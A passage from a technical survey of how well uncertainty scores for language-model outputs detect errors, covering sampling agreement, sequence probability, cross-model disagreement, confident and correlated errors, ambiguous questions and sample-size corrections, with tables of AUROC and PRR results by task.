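| Summaries (XSum) | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The product had the best average in all three tasks, with the largest gain in translation. The gain in question answering was small and uneven. On CoQA, for example, multiplying dissimilarity by sequence probability gave slightly worse results than dissimilarity alone for two of the three models.

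Multiplying can also make the results much worse. When Vashurin and colleagues scored the most probable of the sampled answers on GSM8K, dissimilarity alone had PRRs of 0.80 to 0.98, and the product only 0.50 to 0.56. The most probable sample was right in 19% to 26% of cases, while greedy answers were right in 38% to 78%. A likely explanation is that short, unfinished solutions have high probabilities because they contain few tokens, so the first factor indicates low uncertainty even though they differ from the full solutions. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens raised the PRR to between 0.93 and 1.00.

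CoCoA also had a lower AUROC than sequence probability on GSM8K in the experiment by Hobelsberger and colleagues (0.786 versus 0.838). Their version used an entailment model and ten samples per question. They don't explain the drop, but it may be because entailment models are bad at detecting whether two pieces of arithmetic agree.

The product also fails to detect confident errors. If all the samples repeat the same wrong answer, the dissimilarity is zero, so the score is zero however improbable the answer was.

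### Translations, summaries and single claims

The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on summaries. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, sampling-based scores did best on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, and most scores based on token probabilities were no better than random. In the CoCoA experiments, sequence probability was useful on the same dataset. Dissimilarity alone was nearly useless there for Llama (0.02) and Mistral (0.05), but not for Falcon (0.23).

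Much of this is probably because the LM-Polygraph benchmark compared each output with a reference summary, while the CoCoA experiments measured whether the summary agreed with the original article. Two summaries can both be faithful to an article and still pick out different facts, so a low similarity between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. But a summary that stays close to the article's own words is both faithful and probable under the model. There is therefore little reason to rely on similarity between samples alone to catch invented facts in summaries.

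For translation, the best method likewise depended on the quality measure. Vashurin and colleagues found no clear winner with COMET, a model that rates translations, but entailment-based similarity was clearly best with AlignScore, which checks factual agreement between two texts. In the CoCoA experiments, which used COMET, the cross-encoder beat both an entailment model and word overlap on translation. For Mistral 7B on German–English translation, the product had a PRR of 0.60 with the cross-encoder, 0.55 with word overlap and 0.48 with entailment. On CoQA and TriviaQA, entailment was usually slightly better than the cross-encoder.

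A single uncertainty score for a text with many claims doesn't show which of them are wrong. Comparing whole samples doesn't either, since a second biography of the same person may leave out the fact in question. The LM-Polygraph benchmark therefore tested scores for individual claims. Models wrote biographies of 100 famous people, and GPT-4 split the texts into claims and judged whether each was true.

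*Claim-conditioned probability* performed best. It replaces individual tokens in a claim with alternatives that the model considered, and checks whether the meaning changes. Replacing "was born" with "born" barely changes the meaning, while replacing one year with another changes it a lot. On English biographies written by Mistral 7B, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability computed over the claim's tokens. For other combinations of model and language, its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.73. It needs token probabilities but no repeated sampling.

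### Computer programs

The similarity of two programs' text doesn't always show whether they behave the same way. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, give an example in which a program has to count passengers over 60 from text records. The age is in the 12th and 13th characters of each record. Three programs by codegen-6B-mono, a small older code model, have the same loop and comparison, but each reads a different set of characters, and none reads the right ones. Three programs by GPT-3.5 have different loops and variable names, and all of them are correct. A comparison of the text would find more agreement among the wrong programs than among the correct ones.

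Sharma and David group programs by what they do. They use *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual inputs and records the conditions under which it takes each path. They then search for an input on which two programs give different results. If they find none within ten seconds, they put the programs in the same group, so they will miss some real differences. The uncertainty score is a version of semantic entropy over these groups.

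The code experiments used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, with five programs per problem. Correctness was the share of tests that the top-ranked program passed. The results are reported as correlations with correctness instead of AUROCs, so a useful uncertainty score should have a strongly negative value. For GPT-3.5 on easy problems, the correlation was −0.56 when programs were grouped by behavior. It was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, when they were grouped with the usual entailment model. The program's probability should correlate positively with correctness, but its correlation was only 0.17. Grouping by behavior worked about as well on harder problems but less well for codegen-6B-mono, where the correlation was −0.24.

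Giving all five programs equal weight worked nearly as well for GPT-3.5 as using their probabilities (−0.51), so the method also works for models that return only text. This is partly because the formula adds up $-\log p$ over the groups, whereas entropy weights each term by $p$. In the passenger example, the three wrong programs have relative probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Their entropy is about 0.005 nats, which indicates almost no uncertainty, but the published score is 7.4. The score therefore depends mainly on how many different behaviors there are.

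When filtering GPT-3.5's programs, the method correctly accepted or rejected them in 81.2% of cases, compared with 36.5% for the program's probability. It rejected good programs in another 17.5% of cases, which leaves 1.3% in which it accepted bad ones, so the paper's figure of 0.01% for accepting bad programs can't be right. The corrected rate is still low, and the method's main drawback is the number of good programs it rejects.

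Text comparison can help with some code, since word overlap had some success with SQL queries. Those are usually short and uniform, while the LiveCodeBench programs averaged about 200 tokens and could vary much more without changing what they do. Both models in the LiveCodeBench test are old, so results for current coding models could be better or worse.

### Mathematics and exact final answers

In mathematics, the final answer is usually a number, so we can extract it from each sample, treat 26 and 26.00 as equal, and compute the entropy of the counts without an encoder or an entailment model. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *answer instability* and tests it on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with five samples per prompt at temperature 0.7. The 130 prompts were 50 problems from GSM8K, 50 questions from MMLU and 30 instructions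 with a formal requirement, such as writing a sentence without digits.

With five samples, entropy can take only a few values. It is zero if all five agree, 0.50 nats for a four-to-one split and 0.67 for a three-to-two split. Most of the information is in whether the answers were unanimous. Of the 421 unanimous cases, 9.5% were wrong, compared with 61.6% of the other 99. Accepting only unanimous answers raised accuracy from 81% to 90.5% and kept 81% of the prompts. But in 40 of the 101 errors, all five samples agreed, so this method could not have detected them.

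AUROC was 0.680 on the math problems, 0.656 on MMLU and 0.963 on the formal requirements. The last figure shouldn't count for much, because a program first checked whether each sample met the requirement, and the entropy measured the split between passes and failures. Anyone who can run that check already knows which answers are right. The math figure is uncertain, because only 12 of the four models' 200 math answers were wrong. For GPT-4o across all tasks, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.51 to 0.77.

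Arana and colleagues also report that instability did as well as semantic entropy. This was almost inevitable in their setup, because their version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match and so measures practically the same thing as instability.

In a further experiment, the models were asked to try again, step by step, whenever their answers differed. Accuracy rose to 92.3%, and to 100% when the models retried every prompt. Accuracy would be exactly this high if every retry were correct, which is hard to believe for difficult multiple-choice questions, so these results are not good evidence that retrying works.

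The results of Hobelsberger and colleagues include a larger, indirect test of the same idea. They sampled five answers to each GSM8K problem, each with a stated confidence, and computed the most common answer's share of the total confidence. The model was nearly always close to 100% confident, so this is almost the same as the share of samples that agree. AUROC was 0.775 when the model produced all five answers in one response and 0.736 when it produced them separately, on about 465 problems each. Agreement on the final number separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence (0.548) but less well than sequence probability (0.838).

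Sequence probability doesn't always do so well in mathematics. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, it fell well behind the best methods on GSM8K, where the models wrote out full solutions. The reference solutions averaged about 129 tokens, whereas Hobelsberger and colleagues asked for a short final answer. A full solution contains many choices of wording that lower its probability without affecting the result. For long solutions, comparing the final answers across samples is probably safer. It also works for models like GPT-6 Astra that return no probabilities, where sequence probability can't be used.

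Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from autumn 2025, are the newest models in any of these comparisons. Sonnet made no errors on the 50 math problems, so its results can't be used to measure how well an uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones. Testing such scores on stronger models requires much harder problems.

### Divergence between the steps of one solution

KL divergence and cosine similarity can also compare the steps within a single solution. Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *EvalQReason*, do this without any sampling, for models of 7 billion parameters:

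1. The model writes one solution in numbered steps, always choosing the most likely token.
2. For each step, the next-token distributions at all positions are averaged into one distribution over the vocabulary.
3. KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, cosine similarity and two other measures compare each step with the next one, or with the final step.
4. A classifier learns from labeled solutions to predict correctness from these values.

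The cosine here compares two lists of token probabilities, so it doesn't need an encoder. An averaged distribution mostly reflects which words and symbols are likely in a step, so a high divergence means the solution has moved on to different material, which may or may not be a mistake.

Of the five measures, KL divergence separated right and wrong solutions most clearly. On the easiest problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, it was around 4 to 6 nats between the steps of Qwen2.5-7B's right solutions and 6 to 10 for wrong ones. Simple classifiers that compared neighboring steps had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on MATH-500. Neural networks given the values in order reached 0.90 there, and the best result on any dataset was 0.97.

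These figures are hard to interpret for several reasons. Freja and colleagues describe the method as needing no labels, but the classifiers learn from solutions already marked right or wrong. Ordinary measures of spread don't need such labels. The AIME data for Qwen2.5-7B contain only 33 right solutions, so any test set drawn from them has very few. Long solutions were also wrong more often. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 60% of its short solutions and 31% of its long ones. A classifier could use this difference in length without learning anything from the divergences. A natural control would be a classifier given only the number of steps.

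### Medical questions

The same method did much worse on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. With the simple classifiers, AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained on medical conversations. The divergence curves for right and wrong answers were nearly identical. Longer solutions were not consistently less accurate either, so the classifiers could not use length to identify wrong answers.

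Freja and colleagues conclude that medical reasoning depends on something that these step-by-step distributions barely capture. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that has learned a false claim about a drug can reason from it as smoothly as from a true one, while a mistake in algebra is more likely to disrupt the steps that follow.

The result is based on a single solution per question, so repeated samples might still do better. Phillips and colleagues, for example, report that their volume-based score beat earlier ones on medical questions. The natural baseline on MedQA would be the probability of the chosen letter, as it is on MMLU, because the questions have lettered options.

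### Scores by task

The table lists the measure with the best support for each task. Most of the scores come from open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Scores of different kinds can't be compared.

| Task | Best-supported measure | Typical score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | Sequence probability, or agreement if there are no probabilities | AUROC 0.84, or about 0.80 | Both miss confident errors |
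| Multiple choice | Probability of the chosen option | PRR 0.71 | Needs token probabilities |
| Translation | Similarity times sequence probability | PRR 0.51 | The best method changes with the quality measure |
| Summaries, judged by faithfulness | Similarity times sequence probability | PRR 0.32 | Weak overall, and similarity alone is weaker still |
| Claims in biographies | Claim-conditioned probability | AUROC 0.61–0.74 | Needs token probabilities |
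| SQL queries | Word overlap between samples | AUROC 0.74–0.76 | High temperatures may have made errors easier to detect |
| Programs | Entropy over groups with the same behavior | Correlation −0.56 with correctness | Tested on old models, and rejects many good programs |
| Math, short answers | Sequence probability | AUROC 0.84 | Drops when the model writes out its solution |
| Math, full solutions | Entropy of the final answers | AUROC 0.68–0.78 | Few errors in the tests of stronger models |
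| Medical exam questions | None clearly; step divergence is the only one with a score here | AUROC 0.56–0.67 | Close to chance, and needs labeled solutions |

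## When do agreement and disagreement between samples mislead?

A model that has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains might repeat it in ten samples out of ten. Every measure of spread would then indicate certainty. If the same model is asked to name a desert animal, it might answer "camel" four times, "scorpion" three times and "fennec fox" three times. All ten answers are right, but their entropy is 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three outcomes. A rule that accepts answers only when the samples agree would therefore accept the myth and reject all three correct animals.

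### What confident errors cost

In the experiment by Arana and colleagues on GPT-4o and Claude models, all five samples agreed in 40 of the 101 errors. Any measure of spread gives those 40 answers the lowest possible score. Even if every right answer had also been unanimous, so that the other 61 errors ranked above all of them, the AUROC would have been only

$$\frac{61}{101} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{40}{101} \approx 0.80$$

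because a tie between a wrong answer and a right one counts as half. No choice of encoder or aggregator can raise this limit.

Drawing more samples helps only a little. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.02, there is an 82% chance that the answer won't appear in ten samples, and a 13% chance that it won't appear in a hundred. Even if it appears twice in a hundred samples, the score barely changes.

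### Several right answers and ambiguous questions

For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions to separate these problems from a lack of knowledge. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and one is ambiguous. They made the ambiguous question by removing key details from the single-answer one until nobody could answer it without asking what was meant. An output for an ambiguous question counted as correct only if it asked for clarification.

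The tests covered 16 uncertainty scores on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and on GPT-4.1. The table gives average prediction rejection ratios, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal.

| Score | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single right answer and ambiguous | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
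| Degree, entailment | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| CoCoA | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 uncertainty scores did worse when questions were ambiguous or had several right answers. Using token probabilities doesn't solve this problem. The performance of sequence probability dropped as much as that of semantic entropy, because a model that is asked to name a desert animal and splits its probability among three correct answers gives each a low probability.

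Goloburda and colleagues found that good answers look uncertain when a question has several right answers. They also found that a model can look certain when it should have asked for clarification, because it keeps answering the same reading of an ambiguous question. Goloburda and colleagues also cite Tomov and colleagues, who showed that existing uncertainty measures can perform almost at chance when uncertainty comes from the task rather than the model.

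The questions come from *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with more than one right answer. AUROC fell much more on them than on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, most of which call for a single answer. According to Goloburda and colleagues, *MAQA* also found that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the top answer falls, while the total probability of the valid answers stays about the same. Using that total would solve the problem, but computing it requires knowing which answers are valid.

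To test whether samples disagree because the question is ambiguous, one can clarify the question and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) attributes uncertainty to the question if the uncertainty drops sharply after a clarification. The paper also notes that a question people have labeled as ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues against using answers to detect ambiguity, because they can hide or exaggerate it. For example, the answer to "Had the war ended by 1950?" is "yes" for both world wars, so comparing answers doesn't reveal the ambiguity. Answers can exaggerate ambiguity when a model is guessing, because it may answer differently after each clarification even if the clarifications hardly differ. The paper's method instead measures the spread of possible interpretations,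 without generating answers. Its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was still only about 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

The objection is right if the aim is to decide whether to ask the user a question. But the agreement on "yes" is useful for deciding whether to trust the answer, because "yes" is right under either reading.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores. This makes sense because varied answers are a stronger sign of error when the question is clear. But the method learns from questions that people have labeled as ambiguous or not, and many fields have no such data.

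### How post-training narrows the answers

Developers train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Developers often fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it on people's preferences between answers, for instance by direct preference optimization (DPO), or use reinforcement learning. Training on preferences can concentrate the model's probability on one kind of answer, whether or not that answer is true.

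*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by the word pairs they shared. With a post-trained model, all ten answers fell into a single group for 40% of the questions. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered that share only to 38%.

The effect of post-training depends heavily on the model. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% after post-training. In a series of models built on Mistral-7B, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after fine-tuning on examples and to 4.0% after DPO. For Tulu 3, a Llama-based model trained with DPO and reinforcement learning, it was 0.5%.

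Liu reports that sampling-based scores have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on questions whose sampled answers all fall into a single group, as any tied scores would. Average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions, so the token probabilities still contain a weak sign of uncertainty when the sampled answers show none.

Part of the narrowing may be in style. If a base model makes the same claim in ten different wordings, grouping its answers by word pairs can produce ten groups, while a post-trained model's more uniform answers fall into one. Grouping by the cosine similarity of embeddings raised the share of questions with only one group from 40% to 79%, which Liu takes as a sign that word pairs understate the problem. However, encoders also place contradictory answers close together, so the answers to some of the additional questions may disagree in ways the encoder missed.

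*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt about creative writing. Earlier work had claimed that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, and that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" form just two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues did not find the two clusters. The earlier work had also used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, so much of the similarity it measured came from answering the same prompt. Some of the effect remained, and changing the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse.

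Post-training can also make agreement between samples a less reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) grouped samples at temperature 1 by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. It tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, so when about 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Calibration was unreliable after post-training, or when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

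Nakkiran and colleagues attribute calibration in base models to the training objective. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree. Lowering the probability of the majority answer on all such questions would improve its predictions of text, so training should already have made this correction. But the model must be able to represent how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing, which is harder when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. The argument no longer applies after reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when it has no such correction left to make, but they have only partial proofs that training finds the corrections.

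A well-calibrated model still makes confident errors. When 95% of its samples agree, the shared answer should be wrong on about one question in twenty. Agreement between a post-trained model's samples can have a good AUROC without being calibrated.

### Comparing a model with other models

An error that one model makes in every sample may not occur in another model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to add a second term to the mean cosine score. Let $\bar s_{\text{self}}$ be the mean cosine between a model's own answers, including self-pairs, and $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$ the mean cosine between its answers and those of other models. Then

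$$\underbrace{1 - \bar s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(1 - \bar s_{\text{self}})}_{\text{within the model}} + \underbrace{(\bar s_{\text{self}} - \bar s_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{between models}}$$

They call the within-model part aleatoric uncertainty and the between-model part epistemic uncertainty. If one model always answers "Sydney", the others always answer "Canberra", and the cosine similarity between the two answers is 0.6, the within-model part is 0 and the between-model part is 0.4. The model's own spread cancels out when the parts are added, so the total is the average dissimilarity between its answers and the other models' answers.

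The between-model part resembles the pairwise KL divergence between models, with similarity in place of log-probability. It is also half of a known measure of the difference between two distributions. If $a$ is the average embedding of the model's answers and $b$ that of the other models' answers, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is

$$\|a - b\|^2 = (\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b) + (\|b\|^2 - a \cdot b)$$

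This equals the energy distance computed with cosine distances. Hamidieh and colleagues use only the first bracket, so they call their measure a one-sided kernel discrepancy.

One side of the measure can be zero or negative even when the models differ, unlike the full measure. Suppose "yes" and "no" have a cosine of 0, and one model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the other models always answer "yes". The first model's self-similarity is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ and its similarity to the others is 0.6, so the between-model part is $0.52 - 0.6 = -0.08$. The total is 0.40, which is still sensible.

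The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Granite-3.0-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 prompts from each of ten datasets, at temperature 0.7. To keep the number of samples equal, the within-model score used ten answers from one model, and the total used two from each of the five. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models for seven of the tasks.

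| Task | Within the model | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| NQ-open | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total also had a higher average than the within-model score on the other three tasks. The large gains on CoQA and translation are uncertain, because each model gave only three to nine wrong answers on those tasks. HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, is better evidence because each model gave 29 to 42 wrong answers. In a smaller test on SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

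More samples from the same model produced a smaller gain. In a separate run on TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 samples raised the within-model AUROC for Mistral-7B from 0.71 to 0.76, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87. Noisy copies of one model also helped less than models from different developers.

Hamidieh and colleagues then let the models decline to answer when uncertainty was high. On HotpotQA, average accuracy was about 63% when the models answered every question. Declining the most uncertain 20% raised it to 66.2% with the within-model score and 69.2% with the total. Declining only questions the models would have got wrong would have raised it to 79%. On most other tasks, accuracy with the two scores differed by about a percentage point, and on TruthfulQA the total was two points worse. Averaged over all rates of declining, the total had the lower error on all ten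 tasks.

Among the most confident answers, the 5% with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had significantly higher between-model uncertainty than right ones. The difference shrank as within-model uncertainty increased. It is therefore sensible to consult other models when a model's own answers agree, although some earlier work did so only when the answers varied.

The choice of comparison function also mattered more for samples from different models than for samples from the same model. On TriviaQA, replacing cosine similarity with an entailment model left the average within-model AUROC at about 0.77 but raised the total from 0.82 to 0.86. This may be because different models give the same answer in different forms, which lowers cosine similarity.

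### When models disagree for other reasons or share an error

The between-model term works when models agree on the right answer and give different wrong answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found that its AUROC was higher on datasets where the models answered the same questions correctly (correlation 0.72). Where the models were right on different questions, one model's right answer often differed from the others' wrong answers and so looked uncertain. On GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, using the total lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Questions with many valid answers are again a problem, because two models can name different desert animals and both be right.

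The most serious failure is a shared error. If all five models repeat the myth about the brain, both parts of the score are zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that they often give the same wrong answer. On questions with four options, two models that err at random would choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions that both get wrong. Two related Llama models did so on 97% of these questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.9%, although no public information links them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that this method may be less reliable with the best models.

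*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so some model had the right answer on about nine in ten of the questions the vote got wrong. A disagreement score would be above zero on those questions, but it couldn't show which model was right.

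*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who fails to foresee a surprising event errs in the same direction. But the gap between models and people suggests that answers from three companies' models amount to much less than three independent opinions.

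### What sampled answers leave out

A model's internal state may contain signs of an error that never appear in its answers. Liang and colleagues tested this by training small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict whether an answer was right. They used 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, with one greedy answer and 20 sampled answers per question.

The simplest probe used only the semantic entropy of the sampled answers, the number of meaning groups and the shares of the largest groups. The next probe also used statistics of the greedy answer's token probabilities. Another added the hidden state of that answer's last token, and the largest added attention patterns and the size of the changes each layer makes. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. PopQA consists of questions about particular people, places and other entities.

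| Information available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus attention and layer changes | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The sampled meanings therefore retain most of the usable information about correctness. The gains from everything else were even smaller for base Qwen2.5-7B and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA and PopQA. Each row of the table includes the information from the rows above it, so the table doesn't show how well token probabilities or hidden states would do alone.

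As Liang and colleagues restricted the test to questions where the model gave its tokens higher probabilities, all the probes did worse. But the hidden state added most for confident errors, which the averages don't show. This makes sense because the sampled meanings look the same for every question on which all 20 samples agree, while the hidden states can still differ.

On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, the hidden state added almost nothing, and this advantage for confident errors disappeared.

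The gain from hidden states may not come from uncertainty alone. A hidden state also reflects the question's subject, so a probe trained on correctness labels could learn which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. This would help predict errors, but the probe might then fail on new subjects.

### Do these methods only cluster answers?

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that confident errors reveal a mistake in how researchers think about uncertainty. It claims that the mainstream methods are all forms of clustering, which means grouping unlabelled data. Semantic entropy uses clustering explicitly. The score from the Laplacian eigenvalues estimates the number of groups, using the same mathematics as spectral clustering. According to the paper, methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true also cluster, because they sort the model's internal states into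 confident and unconfident regions.

Chen and colleagues say that agreement among samples shows that an answer is stable, not that it is true, just as measuring how compact and well separated clusters are doesn't show that they correspond to anything real. They exempt token entropy, ensembles of models and classifiers trained on correctness labels from this criticism.

The description fits semantic entropy and the graph methods well, but it is less convincing for a model's judgment of its own answers. The main evidence there is a plot showing that the hidden states of high-scoring answers lie close together, which would happen with any score that changes smoothly with the hidden state.

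A method that doesn't check whether answers are true can still produce a score that correlates with their truth, as the probes on sampled meanings show, so calling these methods blind to facts is too strong. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises in base models because training on text pushes their probabilities toward the frequencies of right answers. Chen and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that good average scores come mostly from easy cases, and that the correlation fails for confident errors, where it matters most. They are right about unanimous errors, for which any measure of spread has an AUROC of 0.5.

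The exemption for ensembles is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Comparing answers from several models doesn't check them against the truth any more than comparing samples from one model does, and agreement on a shared error looks just as reassuring. The method of Hamidieh and colleagues catches some errors that can't be detected with a single model, but it also compares answers without correctness labels, and only the classifiers trained on those labels use the truth directly.

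### Should uncertainty describe belief or truth?

Chen and colleagues discuss an obvious objection to their work, which is that uncertainty should describe what a model believes. If biased training data gives a model a firm but false belief, an accurate measure should show high confidence, because the fault lies in the model and not in the measure.

Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful for research. But they reply that someone who relies on a model needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that a score indicating confidence in a false answer makes the error more dangerous. They add that researchers already judge uncertainty scores by AUROC against correctness, so the field in effect treats correctness as the target.

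The practical part of this reply is strong. A hospital that uses agreement to decide which answers a doctor must check needs to catch errors, and a score that misses them does not help the patient, even if it faithfully measures the model's belief. The argument from AUROC is weaker. Researchers test uncertainty measures against correctness because there is no ground truth for a model's uncertainty, but that does not make correctness the definition of uncertainty. With 40% of errors unanimous, even a perfect measure of the model's spread would have an AUROC of at most 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 would be due to the model's consistent errors rather than a flaw in the measure.

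Treating the spread of samples as a measure of the model's belief can also mislead, because other factors affect the spread. When a prompt asks for a desert animal, samples can vary widely simply because many answers are correct. Post-training can also narrow the spread without adding knowledge. A developer can use the spread as it is to see whether a new prompt changed a model's behavior, but using it to estimate the chance of error requires checking it against the same model's accuracy on similar questions with known answers.

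Chen and colleagues propose making that check stricter by testing confident answers separately and by measuring how many errors a score catches when it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This would reveal confident errors that an overall AUROC doesn't show. The stricter check also needs far larger tests than most of those described here, because 0.1% of 1,000 right answers is just one answer.

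## How much do the results depend on settings and on how answers are graded?

Suppose a model answers "1912" 80% of the time and "1921" 20% of the time, and the two answers have a cosine of 0.6. If the uncertainty score is the average dissimilarity (one minus the cosine) of two random answers, its expected value is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.128$. With the same model, a sample of ten answers has an 11% chance of containing only "1912", which gives a score of 0, and a 20% chance of containing "1921" three times, which gives a score of 0.187. The score also changes with the temperature and the sampling method, and how good it looks in a test depends on who or what marks the answers as right or wrong.

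### How many samples are enough?

Ten answers form 45 pairs, which seems like plenty of data. But each answer belongs to nine of the pairs, so one unusual answer changes nine cosines at once. The variance of the mean over all pairs of different answers is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{4(N-2)\,\zeta_1 + 2\,\zeta_2}{N(N-1)}$$

where $\zeta_2$ is the variance of a single pair's dissimilarity and $\zeta_1$ is the covariance between two pairs that share an answer. In the example, $\zeta_2$ is 0.035 and $\zeta_1$ is 0.0092, so the standard deviation with ten samples is 0.064, half the size of the score itself. If the 45 pairs were independent, it would be only 0.028. Doubling the samples to 20 gives 190 pairs but only lowers the standard deviation to 0.044, because for large $N$ the variance shrinks with the number of answers and not with the number of pairs.

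The mean cosine without self-pairs is right on average, whatever the number of samples, but entropy computed from counts of each meaning is too low on average. Suppose one meaning has a probability of 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each, for an entropy of 1.50 nats. Ten samples usually miss some of the rarer meanings, and the average entropy of the counts is about 1.20 nats. With 100 samples, it is about 1.47.

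McCabe, Melamed and colleagues address this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If $f_1$ of the $n$ samples have a meaning that appears only once, then $f_1/n$ estimates the chance that the next sample will have a new meaning. The *coverage* $C = 1 - f_1/n$ estimates the total probability of the meanings seen so far. The corrected entropy over the $k$ observed meanings, with shares $\hat p_i$, is

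$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{C \hat p_i \ln (C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - C \hat p_i)^n}$$

The numerator reduces each meaning's share to leave some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning this common would appear in the sample at least once, so rare meanings get more weight. If ten answers split 5, 3, 1 and 1, the coverage is 0.8 and the estimated entropy rises from 1.17 to 1.45 nats.

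Dividing $k$ by $C$ gives an estimated total of five meanings, one more than the four observed. This treats the fraction of meanings observed as equal to their combined probability, so the estimate is probably too low when the unseen meanings are rarer than the others. The division also fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because $C$ is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore use the Laplacian eigenvalue score as a second estimate of the number of meanings, and take the larger of the two when both exist.

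One study tested five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four datasets, comparing estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy from 100. Its correction had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The corrected BioASQ estimates were still typically off by about 0.9 nats. The estimated number of meanings predicted wrong answers better than the corrected entropy did.

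The correction for unseen meanings assumes the groups are correct. If an entailment model splits one meaning into two because of a small difference in wording, the entropy is too high, and the correction raises it further.

### Temperature

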